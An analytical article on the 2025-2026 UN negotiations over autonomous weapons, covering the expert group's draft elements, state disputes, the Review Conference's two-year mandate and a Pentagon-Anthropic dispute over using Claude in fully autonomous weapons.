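The group defined autonomous weapons by what they can do. Hours before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class, and the system chooses among its members, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The Pentagon makes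 much the same distinction. The problem of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive remains.

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements a week later. In his summary, they require control and human judgment to ensure that a weapon's use complies with the law of armed conflict, and they specify how people exercise both. They also include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. These provisions rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

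Earlier drafts show what such requirements might mean in detail, though states changed the text before adopting it. On human judgment, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, contained nearly all the limits in the table above. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to make significant changes to its own mission without a human, including by learning as it operates. People should be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" it should have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" matters when the enemy is jamming, because only the second safeguard still works without a radio link. The draft also included understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias.

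The December draft did not require weapons to be predictable or reliable. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants raised this omission at a meeting. By July the draft required the functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. It also included traceability, explainability and testing in realistic and variable conditions.

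The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that states were still arguing over these words in the final week. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before "predictable", and Britain preferred "sufficiently". Some qualifier is reasonable, since trials cannot rule out every failure. But it would let each state decide for itself what is adequate, much as the Pentagon decides what counts as "sufficient confidence".

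Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the text to call for realistic simulations in testing, while Britain asked whether simulations were necessary in every case. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had urged caution about testing based on "realistic simulations". That caution is sensible if simulation replaces physical trials.

The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a revised draft circulated on September 3, the day before the text was adopted. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The ICRC's two main additions were already missing from the July draft. It contained no ban on targeting people, and it no longer included the limit to targets that are military by nature, which had been in previous versions.

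States also disagree about what they adopted. Austria wanted the elements as the basis for negotiating a treaty. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations, that the references to human judgment set no standard beyond existing law, and that nobody has to control a weapon directly at every moment. It also said the work should not lead to a binding instrument. The agreement is progress on vocabulary, but it does not yet oblige any army to run another trial or shorten the time a drone spends searching.

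### Two more years

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16 until early on November 21. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out campaigners' hopes for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiations.

About 100 countries favoured binding rules, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a mandate. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

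States have agreed on a two-year mandate for a group of experts to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. She called the result a significant achievement, though the UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Existing law continues to apply in the meantime (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

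The ICRC also reminded states that 163 of them had called for negotiations in an October resolution of the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. A year earlier, 156 states had backed a resolution that asked only for work on the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The committee decides by majority, so it can pass measures that the convention cannot, but its resolutions are not binding.

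States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would avoid the veto, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join. The treaty would not directly limit those countries' use of the weapons, though it might influence them by making their allies reluctant to host or buy them. Russia told the September meeting that moving the talks to another forum would be counterproductive.

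### When a supplier sets the limit

Companies can also restrict what armies do with their software. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, partly because the AI company refused to allow its Claude models to be used in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were "not reliable enough" for this, a remark taken up by Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In his public statement that February, he did not object to such weapons in principle. He said they might prove important for national defence and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

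The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

Judging by these statements, the two sides mostly agreed on what to build that year. They disagreed about who decides when a model is reliable enough, and neither statement gave an error rate. Each side had part of the knowledge needed for that decision. Anthropic could examine how its model fails, but it would not normally see the weapon, the mission or the results of military trials. The Pentagon would have all of those but knew less about the model.

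Amodei's claim is plausible for large language models, because small errors add up quickly over a long task and current test methods cover AI agents poorly. It applies much less to a small recogniser that only has to pick out warships on open water. Because the objection is about reliability, it would lapse once someone showed that the model was good enough, whereas the ICRC's ban on targeting people would still apply. A supplier's terms also cover only its own product, and an army that dislikes them can look for another supplier.
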